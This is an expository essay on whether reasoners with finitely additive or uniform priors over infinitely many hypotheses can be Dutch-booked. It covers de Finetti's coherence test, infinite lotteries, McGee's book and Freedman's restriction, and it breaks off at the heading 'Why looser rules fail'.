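# Can reasoners with priors over infinitely many hypotheses be exploited?

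## Bets, prices and priors over infinitely many hypotheses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose money however things turn out. Since the 1920s philosophers and statisticians have used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, because people will accept such a set of bets if and only if their beliefs break those laws. With finitely many possibilities the argument is short and fairly uncontroversial. Problems arise with infinitely many, as when someone must guess a whole number with no information about its size, or estimate a quantity that could lie anywhere on a line. The natural response of treating all the possibilities alike conflicts with the standard rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, and people who break that rule may face sure losses, or changes of belief that they could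 have foreseen. Writers on the foundations of probability still disagree about whether this makes them irrational.

### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. The betting tradition treats it as a price. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise, and will sell the same ticket for 30 cents. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two assumptions behind this. The first is that an agent with credence p in a proposition ought to pay pS for a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true. The second is that an agent who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the two together.

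The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent who has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each for 51 cents, or $1.02 in all. Each ticket pays $1 if the claim it covers is true. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses two cents whether or not the statement is true.

The same method yields the addition rule. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and an agent has credence 0.3 in each but only 0.5 in "A or B". The bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and on B for 0.3 each, 0.6 in total, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent for 0.5. The agent pays out on the combined ticket whatever it collects on the separate ones, so it loses 0.1 in every case. The combined ticket has the same price as the two separate tickets only if the agent's credence in "A or B" is 0.6.

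Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who did most to develop this approach, turned it into a general test that he called coherence. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini 2012) states the test as follows. Take any finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ and any amounts c₁, …, cₙ, positive when the agent sells tickets and negative when the agent buys. The agent's total gain is the sum of cᵢ(P(Eᵢ) − 1) for the events that occur and cᵢP(Eᵢ) for those that do not. Credences are coherent if, for every such list and choice of amounts, the agent avoids a loss in at least one possible outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, both amounts are −1 and the agent loses 0.02 in every case, so the credences are incoherent.

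A conditional bet is called off, and the stake refunded, unless a stated event occurs. Its fair price is the agent's conditional probability. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in H and 0.2 in "A and H", and let q be the price of a ticket on A conditional on H. This ticket pays 1 if A and H both occur, refunds q if H fails, and otherwise pays nothing. An ordinary ticket on "A and H" plus q tickets on "not H" would pay the same, and they cost 0.2 + 0.5q. Setting q equal to that cost gives q = 0.4, which is the ratio P(A and H)/P(H). A bookmaker can make a sure profit at any other price by trading the conditional ticket against the ordinary ones.

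### Finite and countable additivity

The credences above had to satisfy finite additivity, which means that the probability of a union of finitely many exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of exclusive events. For example, if a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, the first head comes on toss 1 with probability 1/2, on toss 2 with probability 1/4, on toss 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, the probability that a head comes at some point. Andrei Kolmogorov made countable additivity an axiom in 1933, and most of modern probability theory depends on it. Kolmogorov wrote that he adopted it "arbitrarily", because researchers had found it expedient (Wenmackers 2023, *Uniform probability in cosmology*).

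No countably additive probability treats all the positive integers alike:

- If each integer has the same probability p, countable additivity requires p + p + p + … = 1.
- If p is greater than 0, the sum passes 1 after finitely many terms.
- If p is 0, the sum is 0.

De Finetti's coherence test does not exclude the case p = 0, because it covers only finite lists of bets. He could prove from it that coherent probabilities are non-negative, assign 1 to the certain event, and are finitely additive, and that these three properties are enough for coherence on any collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not". He declined to extend the test to infinite lists. On Regazzini's account, the total gain from infinitely many bets has no precise meaning without further conditions that are unrelated to what people mean by probability.

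### Three ways to make every integer equally likely

The standard illustration is a fair lottery with one ticket for each positive integer and exactly one winner, called the de Finetti lottery or God's lottery. *Fair infinite lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) lists four things people expect of a fair lottery: every ticket has the same probability of winning, every set of tickets has a probability, the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its tickets, and renumbering the tickets makes no difference. A finite lottery meets all four expectations, but an infinite one cannot, and the expectation about renumbering is the first to fail. The even numbers and the odd numbers can each be matched one to one with all the positive integers, so if renumbering made no difference, the evens, the odds and the whole set would have the same probability x. Since the evens and odds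 together make up the whole set, x + x = x, which makes x 0 when it should be 1.

One way to keep the lottery fair is to use a probability that is finitely but not countably additive. We can start with the uniform distribution on the numbers 1 to n and let n grow. The share of any single number, 1/n, shrinks to 0, while the share of the even numbers approaches 1/2 and that of the multiples of three approaches 1/3. Number theorists call a set's limiting share its natural density. Some sets have no limiting share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of the numbers with an odd number of digits. These make up 9 of the first 99 numbers, 909 of the first 999, and still only 909 of the first 9,999, so their share keeps swinging between about 9 and 91 per cent. A probability defined on every set of integers must still give this set a value.

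Mathematicians fill such gaps with a limit point of the sequence of uniform distributions. This is a probability assignment that, on any finite list of events, infinitely many members of the sequence match as closely as one likes. At least one limit point always exists. Every limit point gives probability 0 to each integer and each finite set, and 1 to the set of all integers. But there are many limit points, and the probability they give to the numbers with an odd number of digits can be any value from 1/11 to 10/11.

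The choice is wider still because "uniform" can mean several things. Schirokauer and Kadane's *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* compares three requirements. The strictest is that any set with a natural density has that density as its probability. A weaker one is that shifting a set by one leaves its probability unchanged. The weakest is that the numbers leaving a given remainder on division by m have probability 1/m. Even under the strictest requirement, some sets can have any probability from 0 to 1. Under the shift requirement, so can the set containing 1, 4–5, 9–11, 16–19 and so on, although its natural density is 1/2.

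The order in which the integers are added also matters. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021), in *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, count from 0 and include the first n² + 1 even numbers but only the first n + 1 odd numbers at stage n. Stage 10 has 101 evens and 11 odds, so about 90 per cent of the numbers are even. This share tends to 1, so in the limit the even numbers have probability 1, even though every stage is uniform and every integer is eventually included. No one can write down a complete example of such a probability. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, shows that its existence depends on a form of the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. Lauwers takes this as a reason to doubt the practical relevance of such probabilities.

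Statisticians more often use an improper prior, a weighting of hypotheses whose total weight is infinite. The flat improper prior gives each integer weight 1. It is countably additive and unique apart from a constant factor. Giving each integer weight 5 instead would lead to the same conclusions once data arrive. The set {1, …, 10} has ten times the weight of the number 7, and conditional on that set each member has probability 1/10. But the flat prior does not supply prices, because its total weight is infinite rather than 1. The price of a ticket on "even" would have to be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

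The flat improper prior and the uniform finitely additive probability both arise from uniform distributions on 1 to n, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that neither determines the other. Given any improper prior, flat or not, and any sequence of ordinary distributions in which the probability of every finite set tends to zero, they construct another sequence that converges to that prior and has the same finitely additive limit points as the original. They do this by mixing in a small amount of probability shaped like the chosen prior and letting that amount shrink to zero. It is too small to affect the limiting probabilities, but it fixes the ratios between the probabilities of individual integers. The improper prior therefore describes relative weights within finite sets, while the finitely additive probability describes how the mass behaves as it leaves them.

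The remaining option is to give each ticket an infinitesimal probability. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. In the theory that Wenmackers describes, an infinite hyperreal number α measures the size of the set of positive integers, and each ticket has probability 1/α. Ten tickets together have probability 10/α, and all the tickets together have probability α/α = 1. Ordinary infinite sums need not exist among the hyperreals, so the theory uses a special notion of limit to reach this total. It also involves a choice about α. The even numbers have probability 1/2 if α is chosen to behave like an even number, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if it is chosen to behave like an odd one. Rounding every infinitesimal to 0 again gives a probability that is only finitely additive.

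| | Merely finitely additive probability | Flat improper prior | Infinitesimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given integer | 0 | weight 1 | 1/α |
| The integers 1 to 10 | 0 | weight 10 | 10/α |
| All even integers | 1/2 | infinite weight | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) |
| All positive integers | 1 | infinite weight | 1 |
| Countable additivity | fails | holds | fails, but a substitute rule holds |
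| How many there are | many | one, apart from a constant factor | many |

### Why anyone wants such a prior

In the second half of 1929, de Finetti came to reject countable additivity as a general rule, contrary to the views of Francesco Paolo Cantelli, the leading Italian probabilist of the day. He defended his position in print against the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. He opposed making countable additivity compulsory but had no objection to assuming it in a particular problem where it was useful.

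De Finetti's main argument was that the laws of probability should constrain how credences fit together but leave open what they are. Countable additivity goes further, because anyone who accepts it must put nearly all the probability in an infinite lottery on some finite set of tickets. Someone who gives ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ, for instance, puts more than 99 per cent on the first seven. Other distributions spread the probability further, but in each of them some finite set of tickets has at least 99 per cent of it. Howson (2024) reports in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti found it strange for a purely formal axiom to impose so heavy a bias, when nobody objects to a uniform distribution over a finite lottery or over the points of an interval.

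De Finetti also argued that it is arbitrary to require additivity for countable collections and stop there. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 gives every point probability 0 and the whole interval probability 1, so standard theory already accepts that additivity can fail for uncountable collections. If intuition favours infinite additivity at all, he argued, it favours additivity for collections of every size, which is unobtainable.

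Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, puts the case in terms of symmetry. With no further information, the holders of any two tickets are in the same position, so an agent should at least be allowed to treat the tickets as equally good. Bartha also describes the philosopher Kevin Kelly's worry about scientific generalisations. Under countable additivity, an investigator who thinks a universal law may be false must expect the first counterexample to turn up within some finite number of observations rather than in the endless remainder. It is odd for a rule of consistency to impose such a substantive opinion about the world.

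The most common objection is that no physical device could draw an integer without favouring some over others, so nobody should have uniform credences. Bartha replies with two coins that look alike, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other with a 0.9 chance of tails. A person who picks one at random knows that it is biased but still has credence 0.5 in heads. Likewise, for every device that favours integer m over integer n, there is another that favours n over m to the same degree. Bartha concedes that this does not settle the dispute, since a critic who rejects equal treatment of the tickets can also reject equal treatment of the devices. The physicist E. T. Jaynes objected instead that infinite sets make sense in probability only as limits of specified finite ones, and that different limiting processes give different answers. The lopsided limiting process that makes even numbers certain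 supports this last point. However, it shows only that a fair lottery leaves much undetermined, which does not make the lottery inconsistent. De Finetti did not consider this a defect, because he expected coherent people to differ.

Statisticians came to flat priors for a more practical reason, which was to express ignorance about an unknown quantity and let the data determine the estimate. The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* present the flat prior as a limit of wider and wider priors. Suppose a measurement of 3 has a bell-shaped error with variance 1, and the prior for the true value is a bell curve centred on 0. If the prior has variance 1, the updated estimate is 1.5, halfway between prior and data. If it has variance 100, the estimate is about 2.97. As the prior widens without limit, its influence disappears and the estimate approaches 3, which is the answer the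 flat improper prior gives directly.

### Conditional probability when the condition has probability zero

In a fair infinite lottery with finitely additive credences, every ticket has probability 0. Suppose a reliable witness reports that the winning number is 3 or 8. The obvious credence in 3 is now 1/2, but the ratio formula gives 0/0. Deriving the formula from bets doesn't determine the credence either. The prior credence that the number is 3 or 8 is 0, so the equation for the price q of a bet conditional on it becomes q = 0 + q, which every q satisfies.

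De Finetti and the American mathematician Lester Dubins therefore took conditional probability as a primitive notion, which an agent specifies directly instead of calculating it from unconditional credences. *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (Dubins 1975) uses full conditional probabilities, which assign a value to A given B for every event A and every event B that is not impossible. Given any B, these values must form a finitely additive probability in which B has probability 1. They must also obey the multiplication rule, which says that the probability of "A and B" given C equals the probability of B given C times the probability of A given "B and C". In the lottery, let A be "the winner is 3", B be "the winner is 3 or 8" and C be "the winner is 3, 8 or 9". All three events have unconditional probability 0, but B has probability 2/3 given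 C, and A has probability 1/2 given "B and C", so A has probability 1/3 given C.

In Kolmogorov's theory, by contrast, a probability conditional on a null event is defined only relative to a chosen family of events, and it must satisfy an averaging formula that relates conditional probabilities to unconditional ones. An agent who specifies conditional probabilities directly can violate that formula across an infinite partition, an infinite set of events of which exactly one must occur.

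### Two harms

An agent who treats the integers alike may be harmed in two ways, one of them financial. An agent who assigns credence 0 to each ticket winning the lottery will give the tickets away, and someone who collects all of them is certain to hold the winner.

The other is a change of belief that the agent could have predicted, and it needs no bets. Howson describes an example that Dubins sent to de Finetti. A number is about to appear on a screen. Under hypothesis A, it comes from a fair infinite lottery, so each number has probability 0. Under hypothesis B, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. The agent gives each hypothesis credence 1/2. If the number is 3, A contributes 1/2 × 0 = 0 to the probability of that result and B contributes 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, so the agent's credence in B rises to 1. The same happens whichever number appears. The agent therefore knows before looking that it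 will become certain of B, yet its credence in B is still 1/2. Howson regards this as very close to a contradiction. The agent can also lose money, because a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on A at a price based on its credence of 1/2, then buy the ticket back for nothing once the number has appeared.

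## Sure loss from infinitely many simple bets

The fair lottery is the simplest case of a sure loss. A bookmaker can inflict one on any agent whose credences are finitely but not countably additive, even if none of those credences is 0.

### Building the book

Suppose a machine will either print one positive integer or stay blank. An agent has credence 0.8 that it will print a number, 0.1 that it will print 1, 0.05 that it will print 2, 0.025 that it will print 3, and so on, halving each time. The credences in the individual numbers add up to only 0.2, which is 0.6 less than the credence in "some number". Finite additivity still holds. The first three numbers have a total credence of 0.175, which leaves 0.625 for "a number above 3". The first ten leave slightly more than 0.6 for "a number above 10", and the remainder stays above 0.6 for any finite list.

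The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on "some number" for 0.8 and buys from the agent a ticket on each number, all at the agent's own prices. The agent has now paid 0.8 and collected 0.2, so it is down 0.6. If the machine stays blank, no ticket pays. If it prints a number, the agent wins 1 on the ticket it bought and owes 1 on the ticket it sold for that number, so it is still down 0.6.

Lopez-Wild (2026) shows how to construct the bets in general in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Let A₁, A₂, … be exclusive events, let A be the event that one of them occurs, and let d be P(A) minus the sum of all the P(Aᵢ). The agent buys a ticket on A and sells one on each Aᵢ. The payouts cancel, so it loses d in every outcome. A finitely additive agent can't have a negative d, because if its credences in the Aᵢ added up to more than P(A), some finite number of them would too. So whenever such an agent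 violates countable additivity, d is positive and the bookmaker collects it. In the fair lottery d is 1, the largest it can be.

The loss becomes certain only when the bookmaker has bought a ticket on every number. Suppose the bookmaker stops after buying tickets on 1, 2 and 3. The agent has paid 0.8 and collected 0.175. It loses 0.625 if the machine stays blank or prints one of those three numbers, and gains 0.375 if the machine prints a larger one. Its credence in the loss is 0.375 and its credence in the gain is 0.625, so its expected gain is zero and it regards the position as fair. Even if the bookmaker bought tickets on the first three million numbers, the agent would still come out ahead if the machine printed a larger one.

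The argument goes back at least to Adams's *On Rational Betting Systems* (1962). As Stern and Kadane explain in *Coherence of Countably Many Bets* (2013), Adams allowed an infinite list of bets only if the sizes of the individual gains and losses add up to a finite total in every outcome. Under that condition, an agent must have countably additive credences to avoid a uniform loss, meaning a loss of at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome.

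Jon Williamson gave another version in 1999, which Easwaran sets out in *Why Countable Additivity?* Williamson required that only a finite amount of money change hands when the agent buys and sells the tickets. Without some such limit, a bookmaker can use infinitely many bets to guarantee a loss even for countably additive agents. Williamson also proved a converse: if the agent's credences across a partition are non-negative and add up to 1, the agent gets its money back in at least one outcome. This is because the total price of any tickets on those events is a weighted average of what they pay in each outcome, and an average cannot be larger than every number that goes into it.

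### Infinitesimal credences

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) show in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that giving the tickets an infinitesimal credence instead of credence 0 does not solve the problem. In their story, God will pick one planet from an infinite collection, and the archangel Gabriel gives each planet the same infinitesimal probability of being picked. Satan numbers the planets and offers Gabriel one bet on each. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ.

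Gabriel finds every bet favourable. The first is worth almost 50 cents to him. The fortieth is worth less than a trillionth of a dollar, but that is still an ordinary positive number, so it outweighs an infinitesimal chance of losing $2. If Gabriel takes all the bets and God picks planet 3, Gabriel pays $2 and wins every other bet. His winnings are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, which is 1 minus the missing 1/8, or $0.875, so he loses $1.125 overall. In general, he loses $1 plus $1/2ⁿ when God picks planet n, so he always loses more than a dollar.

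In a fair lottery with finitely many tickets, only the early bets are favourable. With 1,000 tickets, each bet has a 1/1,000 chance of losing $2, which is an average loss of 0.2 cents. The eighth bet offers about 0.39 cents against this and the ninth only about 0.195, so the first eight bets are favourable and the other 992 are not. With a million tickets, the first eighteen are favourable. The cut-off rises without limit as tickets are added, and in the infinite lottery Gabriel never reaches a bet that he ought to refuse.

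Bartha mentions a way that agents with infinitesimal credences might avoid a sure loss. Under the hyperreal theory's special rule for infinite sums, an agent who sells every ticket for 1/α might collect 1 in total, exactly enough to pay the winner. This doesn't help Gabriel, because he receives ordinary amounts of money that add up to at most a dollar. But the rule does let him foresee his loss, since he expects to pay 2/α on each of α tickets, or 2 in total, and receives at most 1. He can therefore judge the whole collection of bets to be bad even though he judges each one to be good.

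### Agents who accept only favourable bets

An agent might not give away lottery tickets even if its credence that each will win is 0, because it gains nothing by doing so and might have to pay out. Lopez-Wild uses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's premise that a rational agent may trade at exactly the price its credence sets, but only has to trade at a better one.

Easwaran develops a suggestion by Brian Skyrms that deals with this. The bookmaker adds a small bonus to each price, and the bonuses shrink fast enough that they don't use up the profit. In the fair lottery, the agent can sell ticket 1 for 1/3, ticket 2 for 1/9, ticket 3 for 1/27, and so on. It considers each sale strictly favourable because it values each ticket at 0. Its receipts add up to 1/2 and it must pay 1 on the winning ticket, so it loses 1/2 whichever ticket wins.

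This is also relevant to de Finetti's complaint that it is arbitrary to require additivity for countable collections but not larger ones. Easwaran points out that Williamson's argument, which uses exactly fair prices, works for a partition of any size. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on an interval. Each point has probability 0, so an agent trading at fair prices would give away, for every point, a ticket that pays 1 if the dart lands there, and would lose 1. The argument would then rule out this uniform distribution, which nearly everyone accepts.

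The uncountable book fails if the bookmaker must pay a positive bonus on every ticket. If the bonuses had a finite total, only finitely many could exceed 1/10, only finitely many could exceed 1/100, and so on, so we could list them all and the collection would be countable. The total must therefore be infinite, which outweighs any loss. So if an agent insists on favourable prices, a bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss for violating countable additivity, but not for violating additivity only over larger collections. This makes the line between countable and uncountable less arbitrary, though it does not yet show that an agent must be held to infinitely many bets at once.

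Easwaran has a second argument that uses no bets, adapted from Alexander Pruss. He compares the fair lottery with one in which the winning number is the toss on which a coin first lands heads, so that number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Every number is more likely to win the coin lottery, whether its probability in the fair lottery is 0 or infinitesimal. Every ticket-holder would therefore prefer the coin lottery, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran considers this absurd and concludes that the fair lottery does not have a genuine probability function. A follower of de Finetti can reply that it seems absurd because we are used to finite lotteries, where the chances of all the tickets add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. The two sides disagree about whether the chances of infinitely many tickets must also add up to 1.

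### De Finetti's reply

De Finetti limited coherence to finite lists of bets partly because infinitely many bets may have no definite total gain. In Stern and Kadane's example, someone who alternately buys and sells the same ticket forever has no definite final position. This is a valid concern about infinite betting in general, but it does not affect the book against the owner of the number machine. The owner pays 0.8 and collects 0.2, and at most two tickets pay out, so the owner has a definite loss of 0.6.

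De Finetti's other objection, that a test with infinitely many bets assumes what it is supposed to prove, is more serious. A Dutch book argument assumes that bets that are fair separately are also fair together. Howson reports that de Finetti called this "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk" and admitted that it is strictly false, since people dislike large risks. De Finetti thought it was a good enough approximation for the finite rules of probability, such as the addition rule, because the arguments for them need at most three bets and the stakes can be small.

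For countable additivity, the assumption has to cover infinitely many bets, which makes it equivalent to the conclusion. A set of tickets, one on each number, pays exactly what a single ticket on "some number" pays. Assuming that the set is worth the sum of the separate prices therefore means assuming that P(A) equals the sum of the P(Aᵢ). The agent with the number machine denies this. Its prices for the separate tickets add up to 0.2, but it values the complete set at 0.8. It can accept any finite selection of the bookmaker's offers and still turn down the whole list, because it sees that accepting them all would cost it 0.6.

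An agent with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation might try the same excuse, offering to buy either ticket but not both. The excuse is weaker in this case, because if one fair bet leaves the agent no worse off by its own assessment, and a second small bet is still fair once it holds the first, it has no reason to refuse the second. Repeating this step justifies accepting any finite number of bets, but not infinitely many. Howson accepts the mathematical result that countable additivity is what protects an agent from sure loss when only a finite sum changes hands. The dispute is over whether this result has any bearing on rationality.

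Stern and Kadane ask why de Finetti's restriction to finite lists should apply to a broker, since a simple plan such as "bet on heads until heads comes up" has no upper limit on its length. De Finetti can reply that a person following the plan makes only finitely many bets if heads ever comes up. But a person can describe and agree to the plan in one sentence, and it is hard to see why a theory of rational betting should exclude it.

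### Why the loss must also be uniform

De Finetti's test also has to ignore sure losses that are not uniform. With finitely many bets on events, every sure loss is uniform, because there are only finitely many possible results and one of them is the smallest loss. Sure losses can be non-uniform when the agent also sets prices for quantities. For example, a contract X on the fair lottery pays 1/i if the number i wins, so it always pays more than zero.

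A finitely additive agent must still price X at 0. A contract that pays 1 if the winner is below 1,000 and 0.001 otherwise never pays less than X. The agent has credence 0 that the winner is below 1,000, so it values this contract at 0.001 and can value X at no more than that. Using a million instead of 1,000 lowers the bound to 0.000001, and larger numbers lower it below any positive price. The agent will therefore sell X for nothing and lose money in every outcome on a single bet.

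The agent's only defence is that the loss, though certain, has no minimum size. It cannot object that someone has combined too many bets. De Finetti's test therefore needs both restrictions to protect the fair lottery. The agent would fail by giving away the tickets if the test covered infinitely many bets, and by giving away X if it counted losses of any size.

Easwaran's stricter agents, who demand a strictly favourable price, are safer with X than with the tickets. They will sell X for 0.001 but not for 0, and at 0.001 they make a profit whenever the winning number is above 1,000. The book built from infinitely many tickets still guarantees them a loss. De Finetti's defence therefore depends more on the finite restriction than on the uniform one.

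A form of the problem remains even if nobody trades. Stinchcombe's *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (1997) starts from the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived credences from a person's preferences among acts. Those axioms yield credences that are finitely additive but not always countably additive. Stinchcombe notes that people whose credences are not countably additive can be money-pumped, and can also be indifferent between one act and another that does better in every state of the world. An agent who values X at 0 has the second problem, since it is indifferent between X and nothing.

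### Coherence without bets

De Finetti had a second test that avoids some of these difficulties. It penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Credences fail the test if some other set would reduce the total penalty by at least a fixed amount in every outcome. For example, credences of 0.51 in a statement and in its negation fail because their total penalty is 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever is true, and changing both to 0.5 would lower it to 0.5. Howson reports that de Finetti proved the two tests equivalent for finite lists and came to prefer the second, because people's strategic calculations can distort the bets they offer.

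The betting test and the penalty test give different results when we apply them to all the lottery tickets at once. Credences of 0 have a total penalty of 1, whichever ticket wins. With alternative credences x₁, x₂, …, the total penalty if ticket n wins is 1 − 2xₙ plus the sum of all the squares. For this to be less than 1 in every outcome, each xₙ would have to exceed half the sum of the squares. But then infinitely many credences would exceed the same positive number, making the sum of their squares infinite. No alternative does better in every outcome, so the fair lottery passes the infinite penalty test although it fails the infinite betting test. This helps de Finetti because it suggests that the sure loss depends on how betting combines credences and not only on the credences themselves.

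But Howson's support for de Finetti has limits. Dubins's example, in which any number on the screen makes the agent certain of one hypothesis, troubles him more than the countable Dutch book does. He observes that a rule much weaker than countable additivity would block the example. Howson favours this rule, which also prohibits the fair lottery, but leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

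### Tickets that have no price

Bartha keeps both the Dutch book argument and the fair lottery by denying that a single ticket has a price. Any positive price is too high if all tickets must have the same price, and a price of 0 is too low because the buyer would pay nothing and might win. Instead, the agent has a rate at which it will exchange a bet on one event for a bet on another, which Bartha calls a relative betting quotient. The quotient of B relative to A is the number k for which the agent considers it fair to receive k if A occurs and pay 1 if B occurs, doing both if both occur.

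For any two tickets the quotient is 1, meaning that the agent judges them equally likely. The quotient of "3 or 8" relative to 9 is 2. A bookmaker can still make a Dutch book against Bartha's agent if these quotients violate counterparts of the usual finite rules. But "some ticket wins" has no quotient relative to ticket 9, because the quotient is 1,000 for the first thousand tickets, a million for the first million, and no finite number is large enough for all of them. Without a quotient linking a single ticket to a sure payment, the agent has no price at which to sell the ticket.

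Bartha shows that countable additivity holds whenever the separate events and their union all have quotients relative to the same event. An agent with a price for everything must therefore be countably additive, as Adams and Williamson thought. In the lottery, an agent can have a price of 0.5 for "an even number wins" but no price for "the number 2 wins". Countable additivity is then "inapplicable rather than violated", so the lottery is not a counterexample.

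This defeats the original book, in which the agent sells tickets at 0, but it is less effective against Easwaran's. An agent who thinks every positive price is too high for a ticket should be glad to sell ticket 1 for 1/3, ticket 2 for 1/9 and so on, yet it is certain to lose 1/2 if it makes all these sales. To avoid the loss, it must either refuse individual sales that it considers favourable or, as in de Finetti's answer, accept any finite set of the sales but refuse the complete set.

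## Which infinite packages of bets prove anything

The countable Dutch book is meant to show that something is wrong with credences that are not countably additive. But some infinite packages of bets guarantee a loss even for agents whose credences are countably additive. If nobody can escape such packages, losing to one is no sign of irrationality. Defenders of the argument therefore need a rule for which infinite packages count as evidence of irrationality.

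### The argument in three premises

Lopez-Wild takes the form of the argument from Pettigrew's 2020 book on Dutch books:

- An agent with credence p in a proposition may pay up to pS for a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true, and must be willing to pay any price below pS.
- If an agent's credences are not countably additive, some countable list of bets, each of which the agent must accept, loses money overall in every outcome.
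- An agent who is open to such a list is irrational.

An agent need not accept bets at the exactly fair prices of the standard book, so the second premise relies on Skyrms's shrinking bonuses. If the bonuses cost the bookmaker 0.15 in total, the owner of the number machine must accept every bet and still loses 0.45.

Pettigrew rejects the third premise. He relies on an example that the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1999, in which an agent with impeccable credences loses on an infinite list of bets.

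### McGee's book

McGee's agent believes a coin is fair, and its credences about all possible sequences of tosses are countably additive. A bookmaker offers it bets on when the first tails will come. Each bet is void in cases that the table does not mention.

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | −1/2 + 3/2 = 1 |
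| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 | −4 + 5 = 1 |

The list continues in the same way, with bet n winning (n + 1)2ⁿ if the first tails is on toss n. Every bet has an expected value of 1, so the agent must accept each of them. If it accepts them all, it loses 1 overall however the coin lands. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent loses 1 on bet 1, wins 32 on bet 3 and loses 32 on bet 4. If the first tails comes on toss 1, it wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If tails never comes, it loses 1 on bet 1 and the rest are void.

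After ten bets, the agent's running total is a gain of 11,263 if the first tails comes on toss 10 and a loss of 1 otherwise. The chance of the prize is 1/1,024, so the ten bets together have an expected value of 10. Bet 11 cancels this prize and replaces it with one of 24,575 if the first tails comes on toss 11. Each new bet more than doubles the prize and halves its probability, which adds 1 to the expected value. But whichever toss brings the first tails, a later bet cancels the prize for that toss, so the complete package always loses 1. The expected value of an infinite sum of bets is therefore not always the sum of their expected values.

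A package of favorable bets can lose money for certain even when their expected values have a finite sum. Arntzenius and colleagues use a version in which the bets can win $3, $9, $21, $45 and so on, but the next bet cancels each win by losing $1 more than that amount. The expected values are $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents, 6.25 cents and so on, which add up to $2, yet the package loses $1 for certain. Some selections from this list have no expected value. If the agent takes only the odd-numbered bets, the successive contributions to the expected value are 1.5, −2.5, 2.625, −2.875 and so on, and their sum does not converge.

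McGee's bets require prizes whose value grows without limit. *Trust in Bayes* points out, in restating the example, that no outcome has to be infinitely good and value does not have to be proportional to money. An agent for whom nothing is worth more than 1,000 units cannot be exploited this way, because bet 7 would have to offer a win of 1,024. Some decision theorists therefore require rational agents to have an upper limit on how much they value anything.

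Arntzenius and colleagues resist this requirement. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. If the chance is one in a million, the extra years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar, and smaller chances require still larger values. His preferences seem coherent, but no scale with an upper limit can represent them. They also divide each bet among many people, so that each person risks $1 for a possible gain of more than $2. Everyone then has a favourable bet with modest stakes, but the group still loses $1 for certain, so limiting the size of individual bets is not enough.

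### Limiting the running total

McGee's example refutes the premise that losing to any infinite list is irrational. A narrower premise may survive, since the book against the number machine's owner involves no large prizes. The statistician David Freedman gave a suitable restriction in unpublished lecture notes in 2003, which Lopez-Wild describes. Freedman allows an infinite package only if two conditions hold:

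- In every outcome, the running totals approach a definite final total.
- Some fixed number L is larger than every running total, whether a gain or a loss, at every stage and in every outcome.

Under this rule, an agent faces a Dutch book unless its credences are countably additive. The book against the number machine's owner qualifies because its running total stays between −0.8 and 0.4 if the owner first buys the ticket on "some number" and then sells the tickets on 1, 2, 3 and so on at fair prices. McGee's package does not qualify, because its running totals have no upper limit.

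Countably additive agents are safe under Freedman's rule by the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result. If the bets are fair, every running total has an expected value of 0. As bets are added, the running total approaches the final total in every outcome. For a countably additive agent, the probability of outcomes where the two still differ substantially therefore shrinks to 0. The bound limits how much money is at stake in those outcomes, so the expected difference also shrinks to 0. The complete package then has an expected value of 0, which would be impossible if it lost money in every outcome.

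This reasoning fails for the two books in different ways. In McGee's, the running total after n bets differs from the final total only if the first tails comes on toss n. That has probability 1/2ⁿ, but the difference is (n + 1)2ⁿ, so the expected difference is n + 1 and keeps growing. For the number machine's owner, the amount at stake stays close to 1, but the owner's credence in "a number above n" never falls below 0.6. The expected difference is therefore always 0.6, which is what the owner loses at fair prices.

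### Why looser rules fail

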